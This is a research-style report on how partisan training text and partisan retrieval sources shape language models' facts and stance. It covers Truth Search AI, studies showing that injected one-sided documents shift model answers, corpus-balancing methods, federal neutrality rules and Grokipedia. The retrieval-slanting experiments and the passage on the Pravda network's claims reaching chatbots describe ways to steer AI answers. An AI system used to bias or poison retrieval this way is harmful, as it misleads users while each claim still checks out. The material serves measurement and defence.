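3. Train identical models from scratch on left-leaning outlets, right-leaning outlets or a balanced mixture, using the same amount of text. Train further copies with domain names added.
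4. Give every model the same brief, non-political post-training so that it can answer questions.
5. Ask direct, loaded and open questions about each fact, in several wordings.
6. Retrain some models without the articles that state certain facts, to find out whether hints alone are enough.

For each fact, the main result would be

knowledge gap = P(correct | trained on the side it helps) − P(correct | trained on the side it hurts)

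Comparing two models on the same fact keeps a hard question from being mistaken for an effect of slant. A second gap would measure the difference in how likely each model is to volunteer the fact in an open answer. If the knowledge gap were small and this second gap large, the model trained on outlets that play down unwelcome facts would have learned both the facts and the habit of playing them down.

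Researchers could repeat the test with state-controlled news. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state media articles, though its labels describe the outlets, not whether individual articles are true. For countries where the government controls the statistics, researchers would have to get the list of facts from other sources.

The test would need many facts. If models answered about half the questions correctly, detecting an eight-point gap with 80 percent probability would take roughly 600 facts, and a one-point gap would take nearly 40,000. Comparing models on the same facts should reduce these numbers somewhat. Still, a study with 200 facts could easily miss a ten-point gap and lead researchers to conclude wrongly that slanted training text doesn't harm a model's knowledge.

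## What happens when an answer engine searches only partisan sources

An answer engine uses a language model to read the pages a search finds and write a reply that links to them. If the search covers only partisan outlets, the reply could repeat their opinions, miss facts they left out, or both. Journalists got a chance to test this when Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, launched such a tool.

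### Truth Search AI

Trump Media, the platform's parent company, began public testing of Truth Search AI in August 2025. Perplexity, which runs its own answer engine, supplied the technology. Perplexity lets business customers limit which websites the system searches, and Trump Media appears to have set such limits.

Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* compared how Truth Social's Truth Search AI and Perplexity's free public website answered the same seven questions. The questions covered the 2020 election, the storming of the US Capitol by Trump's supporters on January 6, 2021, Trump's impeachments and convictions, Hunter Biden's laptop, Hillary Clinton and a new comedy film. Most of the answers were similar, but the two tools had no sources in common. Fox News's website was the most common or only source in all seven Truth Social answers, and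 the other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version linked to a wider range, including Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico.

Other journalists asked Truth Social's chatbot about Trump's own claims. *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) reported the Washington Post's test, and the Jerusalem Post described a test by the Daily Beast. Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* reprinted questions that The Bulwark, a political site critical of Trump, asked a few months later.

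| Subject | Tested by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump lied about a stolen election in 2020 | The Bulwark | Yes, since courts, official investigations and his own advisers found no evidence of it |
| January 6 | Washington Post | A violent "insurrection" linked to Trump's "baseless claims" of fraud |
| Whether tariffs cost Americans money | The Bulwark | Yes, because importers pay them and largely pass on the cost |
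| Whether tariffs had greatly helped the stock market | Washington Post | The evidence did not support this |
| Whether crime in Washington was out of control | Daily Beast | No, it had been falling in 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether grocery prices had fallen since Trump took office | The Bulwark | No, they had risen modestly |

The Post found that many answers linked to conservative outlets such as Fox News, Newsmax and the Washington Times. The Daily Beast saw mostly Fox News, the Washington Examiner and Newsmax used as sources. In The Verge's *Truth Social's new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News*, every link in the test led to a conservative publication. Mediaite does not list the sources for The Bulwark's answers.

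The tool sometimes agreed with Trump, for example that AI is one of the most important technological revolutions in history. When the Post asked who the best president was, the tool answered that Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents, but added that conservative commentators often chose Trump.

Trump Media has said little about the tool since. Its 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*, mentions a September update that added conversation history. In May 2026, Trump Media (2026) listed features it was developing for Truth Social, including more use of AI, but did not name the search tool. It is unclear whether the tool is still in testing or its sources have changed.

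### Where the unwelcome facts came from

One explanation is that the conservative outlets had reported the facts. This is plausible because partisan outlets publish many unwelcome facts, some of them in wire copy. Fox News, for example, projected that Joe Biden had won in 2020. But the published tests mostly name outlets rather than pages, so readers can't check whether, for instance, a linked article on crime reports that crime fell.

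The closest match is the answer about Obama. Harwell reports that the tool listed a Fox News article from shortly after Trump's second inauguration, but he does not quote the article. Even if the article contained the fact, that would not prove the model took it from there, since Harwell notes that the tool did not specify which sources it had drawn from. *Shit You Can’t Make Up* (2025), a column reposted on a personal blog, says the tool listed Fox News and the Washington Times even for accounts that much of the right-wing media disputes.

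The model may instead have learned the facts in pretraining. The 2020 election and January 6 appear in so much text that a model could describe them without opening a page. But a model whose training ended before 2025 could not have learned that year's crime figures or grocery prices. It could still have guessed correctly that grocery prices had risen, because they usually do.

The filter may also have been looser than it seemed. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, first told the Post that Truth Social had limited the tool's sources. He later said that it probably had, but that Perplexity could not see its customers' settings. The links are better evidence of a filter than his statements, because Truth Search AI could hardly have linked to so many conservative pages by chance. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets received only 1.2 percent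 of the news citations from Perplexity's models, compared with 23.6 percent for left-leaning outlets.

A filter could still have let other pages through. Testers found links to at least seven conservative outlets, but some of them wrote only that "many" or "most" sources were conservative. The model may also have read pages it didn't link to.

These explanations lead to different predictions, depending on the question:

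| Where the model got the fact | Old, famous fact | Recent fact that conservative outlets reported | Recent fact that they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative pages | Correct | Correct | Missing |
| Its training | Correct | Missing | Missing |
| Pages from other outlets | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Many of the journalists' questions were about old, famous facts. A correct answer to such a question is about equally likely under every explanation, so it does little to show which one is right. Asking about a recent fact that the conservative outlets had left out would be much more informative, but a reporter would have to search the outlets' archives to find one.

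Axios's comparison of Truth Search AI with the public version of Perplexity is useful, but the two tools may have differed in more than their sources. The reporters were also logged in to Truth Social and logged out of Perplexity. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that AI agents choosing from a supplied pool of articles cited more right-leaning ones for users who were Republican or distrusted the media. If Truth Search AI used information about its users, that could also have affected its links.

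Many of the questions also asked for a yes or no, so they did not test whether the tool would volunteer an unwelcome fact.

### Adding true but one-sided documents

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the documents. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested whether accurate documents can change the stance of a model's answers:

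1. Choose 210 questions on 42 disputed topics.
2. Add two, four, five or seven documents per topic to the collection that the system searches, all arguing for the same side.
3. Retrieve five documents for each question and have a model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer using only those.
4. Have a different model score each answer as +1 if it supports the proposal, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral, then average the scores.

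The researchers measured the added documents as a share of those that argued about the topic:

share = n / (N + n)

Here n is the number of added documents, and N is the number already in the collection from ProCon, a site that presents arguments for and against policies. Adding seven documents to 30 gives the added documents a share of 19 percent.

| Average share added | Score after adding supporting documents | Score after adding opposing documents |
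|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 percentage points. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and concluded that all 252 made verifiable claims that their sources supported, so fact-checking the documents would not have prevented the shift.

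Four other models, from DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and Google, also shifted towards the added documents. The effect was weakest for Google's Gemma 4, which scored only −0.095 after the researchers added opposing documents.

The experiment may exaggerate how easily a commercial answer engine would shift, because the researchers told the models to use only the retrieved documents, while a commercial engine might let its model draw more on its training. But an engine that searches only partisan outlets could have a far more one-sided collection than any in the experiment.

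Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the slant. Telling the model that its documents might be unbalanced moved the average score in the two most slanted collections only 0.02 to 0.13 points closer to zero. Giving the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and a neutral one moved the score 0.19 to 0.29 points closer. Truth Search AI could use such a quota only if its permitted outlets had published both sides of the argument.

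The researchers measured the stance of the answers but not which facts they contained. An answer could switch from supporting a tax to opposing it and still include all the same figures, or it could keep its stance and drop the most important figure.

*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) studies style and content together. The researchers identified three ideological ways of discussing Covid-19 treatments in 1,117 articles, then had models answer questions using those articles. The answers took on the articles' ideological language. The strength of this effect depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, so a retrieval experiment should keep it fixed.

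### Tracing facts from articles to answers

Lai and colleagues traced individual facts instead of scoring an answer's overall stance. They gave models the left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on a story together, then compared each answer with the facts they had extracted from the single-article answers. They calculated

coverage = unbiased facts in the answer / all unbiased facts extracted

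and, separately for each side,

bias carried over = that side's biased facts in the answer / all its biased facts extracted

When given all three articles, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not filter out the slanted details. It included about 48 percent of the unbiased facts, compared with 55 percent of the biased facts from left-leaning articles, 57 percent from centrist ones and 60 percent from right-leaning ones. The differences between sides were too small to be statistically reliable. Facts labeled biased may still be true.

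Larger models did no better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 included 37 percent of the unbiased facts, compared with 39 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. But the larger version carried over more of the biased facts from every side, including 66 percent of those from centrist articles, compared with 53 percent for the smaller one.

Lai and colleagues also trained two models to prefer less biased answers, which mostly made them include less information. One model's coverage fell from 54 to 21 percent, while the share of biased facts it carried over rose slightly for every side. Its answers contained a lower proportion of biased facts mainly because they contained fewer of the facts the researchers were looking for.

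The mix of articles was always the same, so these results do not show what happens when every article comes from one side. The single-article answers give a better idea. About a third of their facts appeared in only one answer, so switching from a left-leaning to a right-leaning article can change which facts a reader gets, as well as the opinions that come with them.

When retrieved pages lack a fact, the safest response is often for the model to say it doesn't have enough information. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models usually avoided this response when it was inappropriate, but were often wrong when they gave it. Users of a partisan answer engine should not rely on it to warn them about gaps in its sources.

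### What AI browsers drop from news articles

Some web browsers now have built-in AI that summarises the page a user is reading. Because the user chooses the article, the summaries show what a model does with a slanted text it has been given. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, collecting 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right.

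On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in its summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The researchers could not verify the other 14.7 percent from the article. Most of the errors they examined came from imprecise wording or added background, and very few were made up. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

The summaries were also less politically slanted than the articles overall, though most slanted articles received a summary that was no less slanted. About 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and 95 percent of neutral articles received a neutral one.

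The browsers toned down 41 percent of articles that favoured Republicans, but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect differences in how the original articles expressed their views.

The summaries mainly lost features of tone and style:

| Feature of the article | Share of such articles whose summaries reduced it |
|---|---|
| Clickbait or sensationalism | 87% |
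| Highly engaging writing | 78% |
| Personal tone, such as the writer's opinions | 73% |
| Anger | 56% |
| Negativity | 35% |
| Fear | 21% |

The study does not show which facts the summaries dropped. Its accuracy score is the percentage of a summary's sentences that the article supports, so omissions do not lower it. If a browser's summary of the Courier's article accurately reported unemployment and wages but left out the 20,000 new jobs in the ninth paragraph, it would still score 100 percent.

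Removing the tone can also make bias harder to notice. Angry or opinionated writing is a sign that an article may be one-sided, and Xia and colleagues note that such choices can make journalists' biases easier to see. A calm summary may sound neutral while containing only the facts that a partisan editor selected. This may also help explain why Truth Search AI could link to Fox News without sounding like it.

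### An experiment to isolate retrieval

No published study appears to have varied the slant of everything a model can search and then measured facts and stance separately. Yang and colleagues varied the slant but measured only stance, while Lai and colleagues traced facts but kept the mix of articles fixed. A test that combined the two could work like this:

1. Use the same kind of fact list as in the proposed training experiment, but mostly with events after the model's training ended.
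2. Build three indexes, which are the collections that the system searches. One should contain left-leaning articles, one right-leaning articles and one an equal mixture, with the same stories and the same number of articles in each.
3. Use one model with the same instructions, temperature and number of retrieved articles throughout. Give it no information about the user's politics.
4. Ask every question with each index and again with no retrieval, repeating each question several times. Include both direct and open questions.
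5. Save the passages that the model receives, so that researchers can check whether they contain the fact.
6. Score each answer for whether it includes the fact, and separately for its stance.

Researchers would calculate a fact gap in the same way as the knowledge gap, but comparing indexes instead of training sets. They would also calculate

stance shift = average stance with the right-leaning index − average stance with the left-leaning index

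A small fact gap with a large stance shift would mean that partisan sources had changed the model's opinions but not hidden much information from users. For an individual fact that is unwelcome to the right, the results could show where an answer came from:

| No retrieval | Right-leaning index | Left-leaning index | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | The model's training was probably enough |
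| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Outlets on both sides reported the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Right-leaning outlets left it out, or the search missed it |

The saved passages would help distinguish an omission from a failed search. Researchers could also change a figure on a page in a copy of the index, for example from 20,000 new jobs to 30,000. If the model then answered 30,000, it must have used the page. If it still answered 20,000 and no other page gave that figure, it probably relied on its training.

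*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) provides a template for the matched indexes. It uses about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. But the articles come from a collection released in 2023, so current models have probably learned many of the facts already. A new test would need more recent articles.

Matching the stories would also remove one of the main effects of slant, because outlets often differ in which stories they cover. Researchers should repeat the test with each side's complete archives. The difference between the two fact gaps would measure how much information users lose because outlets ignore a story rather than leave facts out of it. These studies mostly cover American news, so a further version could search only Chinese or Russian state media.

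## How to build a balanced or a deliberately slanted corpus

Researchers need to control the slant of their text collections to run the proposed tests of training and retrieval, and developers need to do the same to build an even-handed model. They can take equal numbers of outlets, documents or claims from the left and the right, but each choice gives a different result.

### Twelve facts in a hundred documents

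Suppose twelve true facts about a country's politics come out in one month. Five help the left, five help the right and two are neutral. Outlets on each side report all five facts that help their own side, two that help the other, and both neutral ones. Someone who reads only one side's outlets will find nine of the facts and miss three that help the other side.

Now suppose a corpus contains 100 documents from these outlets, and each document includes all nine facts that its side reports. This table shows how many documents contain each fact:

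| Left-leaning and right-leaning documents | Each of the three facts only the left reports | Each of the three facts only the right reports | Each of the six facts both report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 and 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 99 and 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With a 90-to-10 split between left-leaning and right-leaning documents, the three facts that only the right-leaning documents report appear 10 times each instead of 50, but the corpus still contains all twelve facts. It loses those three only if it has no right-leaning documents. If frequency affected accuracy as much as it did for BLOOM, the drop from 50 to 10 would lower a model's accuracy on the three facts by about seven points.

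Retrieval is more sensitive to the mix, because the model reads only a few documents. If a search returned five of the 100 documents at random, it would miss every right-leaning one 58 percent of the time with a 90–10 split and 3 percent of the time with an even split. Real search engines rank pages by relevance, so a search about one of the three facts would probably still find it, but a search about how the government is doing might not.

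Real documents also contain fewer facts. Suppose each document has a one-in-three chance of including any fact that its side reports. A fact reported only by the right then has a 2 percent chance of being missing from all ten right-leaning documents, but a 44 percent chance if there are only two. A corpus can therefore lose a fact by accident even if it includes both sides.

### Counting outlets, documents or claims

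Suppose the 90 left-leaning documents came from five large outlets and the 10 right-leaning ones from five small outlets. A developer could try to balance this collection in three ways:

| Balanced by | What the developer keeps | Left-only facts | Right-only facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet | All 100 documents | 90 each | 10 each | 100 each |
| Document | 10 documents from each side | 10 each | 10 each | 20 each |
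| Claim | 10 statements of each fact | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |

Each side already has five outlets, so balancing by outlet changes nothing here. To balance by document, the developer has to discard 80 documents or find 80 more from the right.

Balancing by document also works only if both sides filter equally. Otherwise, it favors the side that hides more. Suppose right-leaning outlets stopped reporting any fact that helps the left, while left-leaning outlets carried on as before. An even split of 100 documents would contain 350 mentions of facts that help the right and 250 mentions of facts that help the left.

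Balancing by claim corrects this, but it discards 780 of the collection's 900 statements and depends heavily on the list of claims. If neither side reports a fact because it embarrasses both, it never gets onto the list. A developer who splits one fact into three claims triples its weight. Pretraining also needs whole documents, and this method produces only isolated statements. A more practical approach is to balance whole documents first, count the claims in them, and then add documents that contain the rare claims.

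None of these methods balances stance. All ten statements about falling unemployment might come from articles that praise the government, so the developer has to measure stance separately.

### From raw articles to matched claims

Counting claims takes several steps, and each can introduce its own errors.

A program groups articles about the same event by date and similarity. If the matching criteria are too loose, it will combine different events, as when headline matching paired two unrelated Supreme Court rulings. If they are too tight, it will separate the Courier's first article from a follow-up two days later, and a fact reported in the follow-up will seem to be missing from the Courier's coverage.

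A language model then splits each article into short claims. It may drop the speaker, turning "the opposition leader says hiring has collapsed" into "hiring has collapsed", so the developer should store the speaker separately. It may also mix up people who share a name.

It is safer to mark copied text at this stage and remove it only from the final training text. Ten copies of an agency report are one piece of evidence about whether the report is true, but each copy also shows that an outlet told its readers about it. If the developer deletes the Sentinel's copy before looking for omissions, the Sentinel will appear to have left out a fact that it printed.

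**Matching claims across outlets.** The program has to recognise that "hiring slowed to 20,000" and "employers added 20,000 jobs" report the same fact. GPT-4o mini's judgments about such matches agreed with people's 84 percent of the time. If a matcher is therefore wrong about one fact in six, and it checks all twelve facts against an article that contains nine, it will on average mark four as missing, including 1.5 that are in the article.

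A corpus should **mark omissions**, but even with perfect matching, an absence may not be a political choice. Chen and colleagues point out that one outlet may lack a fact because it is smaller or publishes less often than another. The label should therefore be "not found in this outlet within a week" rather than "suppressed". A consistent coverage gap is better evidence of slant than any single absence.

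**A corpus should keep source and date labels.** Labels for whole outlets are easy to produce, but they are least reliable for obscure outlets. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) put 18 questions about each outlet's views and reliability to GPT-3.5, then trained a simple classifier on the answers. It matched a rating site's verdict of low, mixed or high factual accuracy for 81 percent of outlets, whereas labelling every outlet "high" would have matched 57 percent. The classifier was more accurate for popular and American outlets. GPT-3.5 is now old, but any model's training data will contain less about a small newspaper in Kenya than about CNN. Each document also needs two dates, the date the outlet published it and the date the developer collected it, because websites change their articles.

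**Separating news from opinion.** Not all outlets label opinion clearly, and Ceron and colleagues note that even experts struggle to draw such lines consistently. A description of a country's tax system may seem apolitical, but slightly more emphasis on its inefficiencies makes it political. It is better to label opinion articles than to delete them, because deleting them also removes the unwelcome facts that columnists quote in order to rebut them.

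### The slant of the labelling model

Language models now do most of this labelling, and their own leanings can distort the result. Ceron's classifier found 75 percent of right-leaning news articles but only 59 percent of left-leaning ones. Suppose a developer ran it on a collection and it labelled 750 articles as right-leaning and 750 as left-leaning. If all those labels were correct, the collection would contain about 1,000 right-leaning articles and 1,270 left-leaning ones, so it would have 27 percent more left-leaning articles despite the equal label counts.

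Labels are also less certain on some subjects than others. Ceron and colleagues measured how well two people agreed on whether web documents supported or opposed a policy. Kappa was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

Models disagree most about how slanted a text can be and still count as neutral. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. DeepSeek's model rated 87 percent of the articles neutral, while Anthropic's Claude rated 25 percent neutral. A developer who kept only the articles rated neutral would discard 13 percent of them using DeepSeek's model and 75 percent using Claude.

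All four models gave the same rating to only 24 percent of articles, although their ratings were usually within one point on a five-point scale. They agreed on which encyclopedia was less neutral overall. Models therefore seem better at comparing two collections than at deciding whether a single article is neutral, though Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human ones. Using several models helps, but they may all lean the same way. A developer should also have people from both sides check a sample, and calculate the error rates for left-leaning and right-leaning documents separately.

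### When a slanted corpus is useful

Researchers sometimes want a slanted corpus. One use is to model an audience, as Chu and colleagues did to predict survey answers. To learn how the Sentinel's readers might react to a new tax, a researcher should keep the paper's headlines, repetition and omissions, because a balanced corpus would no longer match what those readers saw.

Researchers can also use a deliberately slanted corpus to test bias detectors without relying on people's inconsistent judgements of real articles. They can take articles that contain all twelve facts, remove three that help one side, and count how many of the three omissions the detector finds. The articles need careful rewriting after the facts are removed, or the detector may learn only to spot awkward gaps.

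A third use is the training experiment proposed earlier, which needs a record of exactly which facts each corpus lacks.

A slanted corpus becomes dangerous when other people use it without knowing about the slant. Fact-checking will not reveal the slant, since a corpus can mislead even when all its claims are verifiable, as were those in the documents Yang and colleagues used to shift models' answers. A warning on the download page may disappear when someone merges the corpus into a larger one. Researchers should therefore record the slant and the missing facts in every file, along with a unique string of characters that lets other developers find and remove the text.

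State-controlled text is especially easy to mistake for neutral text because so much of it reaches the web through other sites, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese-language text.

The Pravda network is a more deliberate case. Its websites republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found such claims in only 5 percent of answers. The study suggested that chatbots cited the network mainly when reputable sources had published little on a subject. If so, adding reliable text on neglected subjects may help more than blocking known propaganda sites.

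### Which publishers allow AI companies to use their text

Developers can only balance a corpus with text they can get. In January 2024 Wired reported on a survey of 44 leading news sites by Originality AI, a company that detects AI-written text. Almost 90 percent of the sites, including the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Guardian, blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages. Fox News, Breitbart and the Daily Caller did not block any of the main AI crawlers.

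If that pattern has lasted, new web collections will contain less left-leaning and mainstream journalism than older ones. The older collections contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. State-controlled outlets that want foreign readers also have little reason to block crawlers. Publishers can change these settings at any time, though. Most blocks are requests that a crawler can ignore, and they don't remove text that companies have already collected or copies on other sites. But some barriers have become stronger. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

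Licences restore some of the missing text:

| AI company | News publishers with licensing deals |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Associated Press and Axel Springer (2023), News Corp (2024), the Guardian and the Washington Post (2025) |
| Amazon | The New York Times (2025) |
| Meta | CNN, USA Today, Fox News, the Daily Caller, the Washington Examiner and Le Monde (2025) |

Meta's list includes outlets from both sides of American politics. OpenAI's does too, because it includes News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. But a licence to show articles in a chatbot's answers may not allow the company to train on them, and the companies have published few of the terms. Licensing also favours large publishers, so a corpus built from licensed text could balance the Post against the Guardian and still lack the small partisan sites that filter facts most heavily. Nearly all of the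 licensed publishers are American or European.

### US federal rules on neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles for them. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

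The details are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo that took effect that December. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
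- guidance for users
- a way for users to report violations

Agencies may also ask about training methods, hidden instructions to the model, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where feasible.

The rule doesn't require vendors to disclose the political balance of their training text. A developer who trained a model on a 90–10 corpus without meaning to slant it might therefore comply, though the model could do badly in a bias test. A model with a declared slant might also be acceptable, since the rule exempts judgements that users can see.

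*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the memo bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. The firm still considers it the federal government's most significant AI regulation up to that point, because the government buys so much that its rules can change how companies design products. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

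Agencies have since put the rules into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on them in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and provided contract templates in a memo dated October 20.

The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for other agencies, has softened the wording. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency's new clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using them at any time. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. The clause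 took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

As with any other use of a labelling model, the results of these tests will depend on which model is used. If the government's judge model behaved like Claude in the encyclopedia study, it would flag far more text than one that behaved like DeepSeek.

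### Grokipedia as a rewritten source

Reference works are often a valued part of training data. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rewrite of Wikipedia by its model, Grok, as an alternative to the original, which Musk considers too liberal. According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, as their licence allows, and added material from elsewhere. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about him. A second article merged his life with that of a baseball coach with the same name. Still, he thought Grok was good at finding obscure details and could add balance to some articles.

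The two encyclopedias also cite different sources. Wikipedia's editors rate sources for reliability, and *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that those they consider generally unreliable made up 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations, 86 percent more than Wikipedia's share. Among Grokipedia articles that did not carry Wikipedia's licence, 11.7 percent cited a source that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 0.9 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles. This comparison assumes that Wikipedia's editors rated the sources fairly, which Musk would dispute. It also covers an early version of Grokipedia, which has since rewritten many articles.

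In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, an average of 39 percent of Grokipedia articles and 30 percent of Wikipedia articles were rated biased. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia tended to favour.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) describes Grokipedia differently. It compares Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians by how conservative the author of each one seemed. Grokipedia's author seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats. On both sites, the author seemed more conservative when the politician was more conservative, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The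 most liberal politicians' biographies therefore seemed further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. An article can sound left-wing and still be unfavourable to its subject, so the two studies may not conflict. But a developer who corrected Grokipedia by shifting every article to the left would make some of its biographies worse.

Grokipedia also shows why dates matter. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no sign of changes to its articles between April 24 and early August 2026. The page about SpaceX, for example, did not mention the company's stock market debut in June. The edit log was also unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March had caused the site to list many accepted edits as rejected. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September, so a copy collected in August would contain nothing newer than April.

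AI systems already use Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 estimate that AI answers had cited it about 356,000 times, compared with roughly 25 million times for Wikipedia. A corpus that includes both encyclopedias should label Grokipedia as machine-written and partly copied from Wikipedia. Otherwise, a claim that appears in both will seem to have two independent sources.

### False balance

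Balance can also make a weak claim look as strong as a well-supported one, which journalists call false balance. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied four leading American newspapers' coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it, although scientists largely agreed on the human role. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta makes a similar complaint about Grokipedia, whose article on vaccines and autism gave prominence to discredited researchers with retracted papers.

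The twelve facts are all true, so balancing them by claim does not give a falsehood equal space. But if one side's outlets also claimed that employers added 120,000 jobs, when the real figure is 20,000, balancing by claim would give each figure ten statements. The usual reply is that developers should weight claims by evidence, so that the statistics bureau's release counts for far more than any number of articles that contradict it. Vlahos and colleagues similarly define neutrality as presenting significant viewpoints in fair proportion, without exaggerating fringe ones. The standard in the federal memo is also accuracy and acknowledgement of uncertainty, not equal time.

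Evidence can settle some questions more fully than others. The question of how many jobs were created has one right answer. Economists may disagree about whether interest rates or the business tax slowed hiring, so a corpus should represent their views in proportion to the research behind them. Whether parliament should repeal the tax is partly a question of values, so a corpus can reasonably give the main positions similar space.

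Someone still has to judge the evidence. Counting how many outlets support a claim favors the side with more outlets, and copied articles add to that advantage. Independent reports and original documents are a better basis, and developers can combine them using the likelihood ratios described earlier.

Even careful judgements can change, so it is safer to keep the original documents, give weak claims less weight, and record the reason and the date. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as scientists and the US government took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. A developer who had deleted every document making that claim in March could not have corrected the corpus in June.
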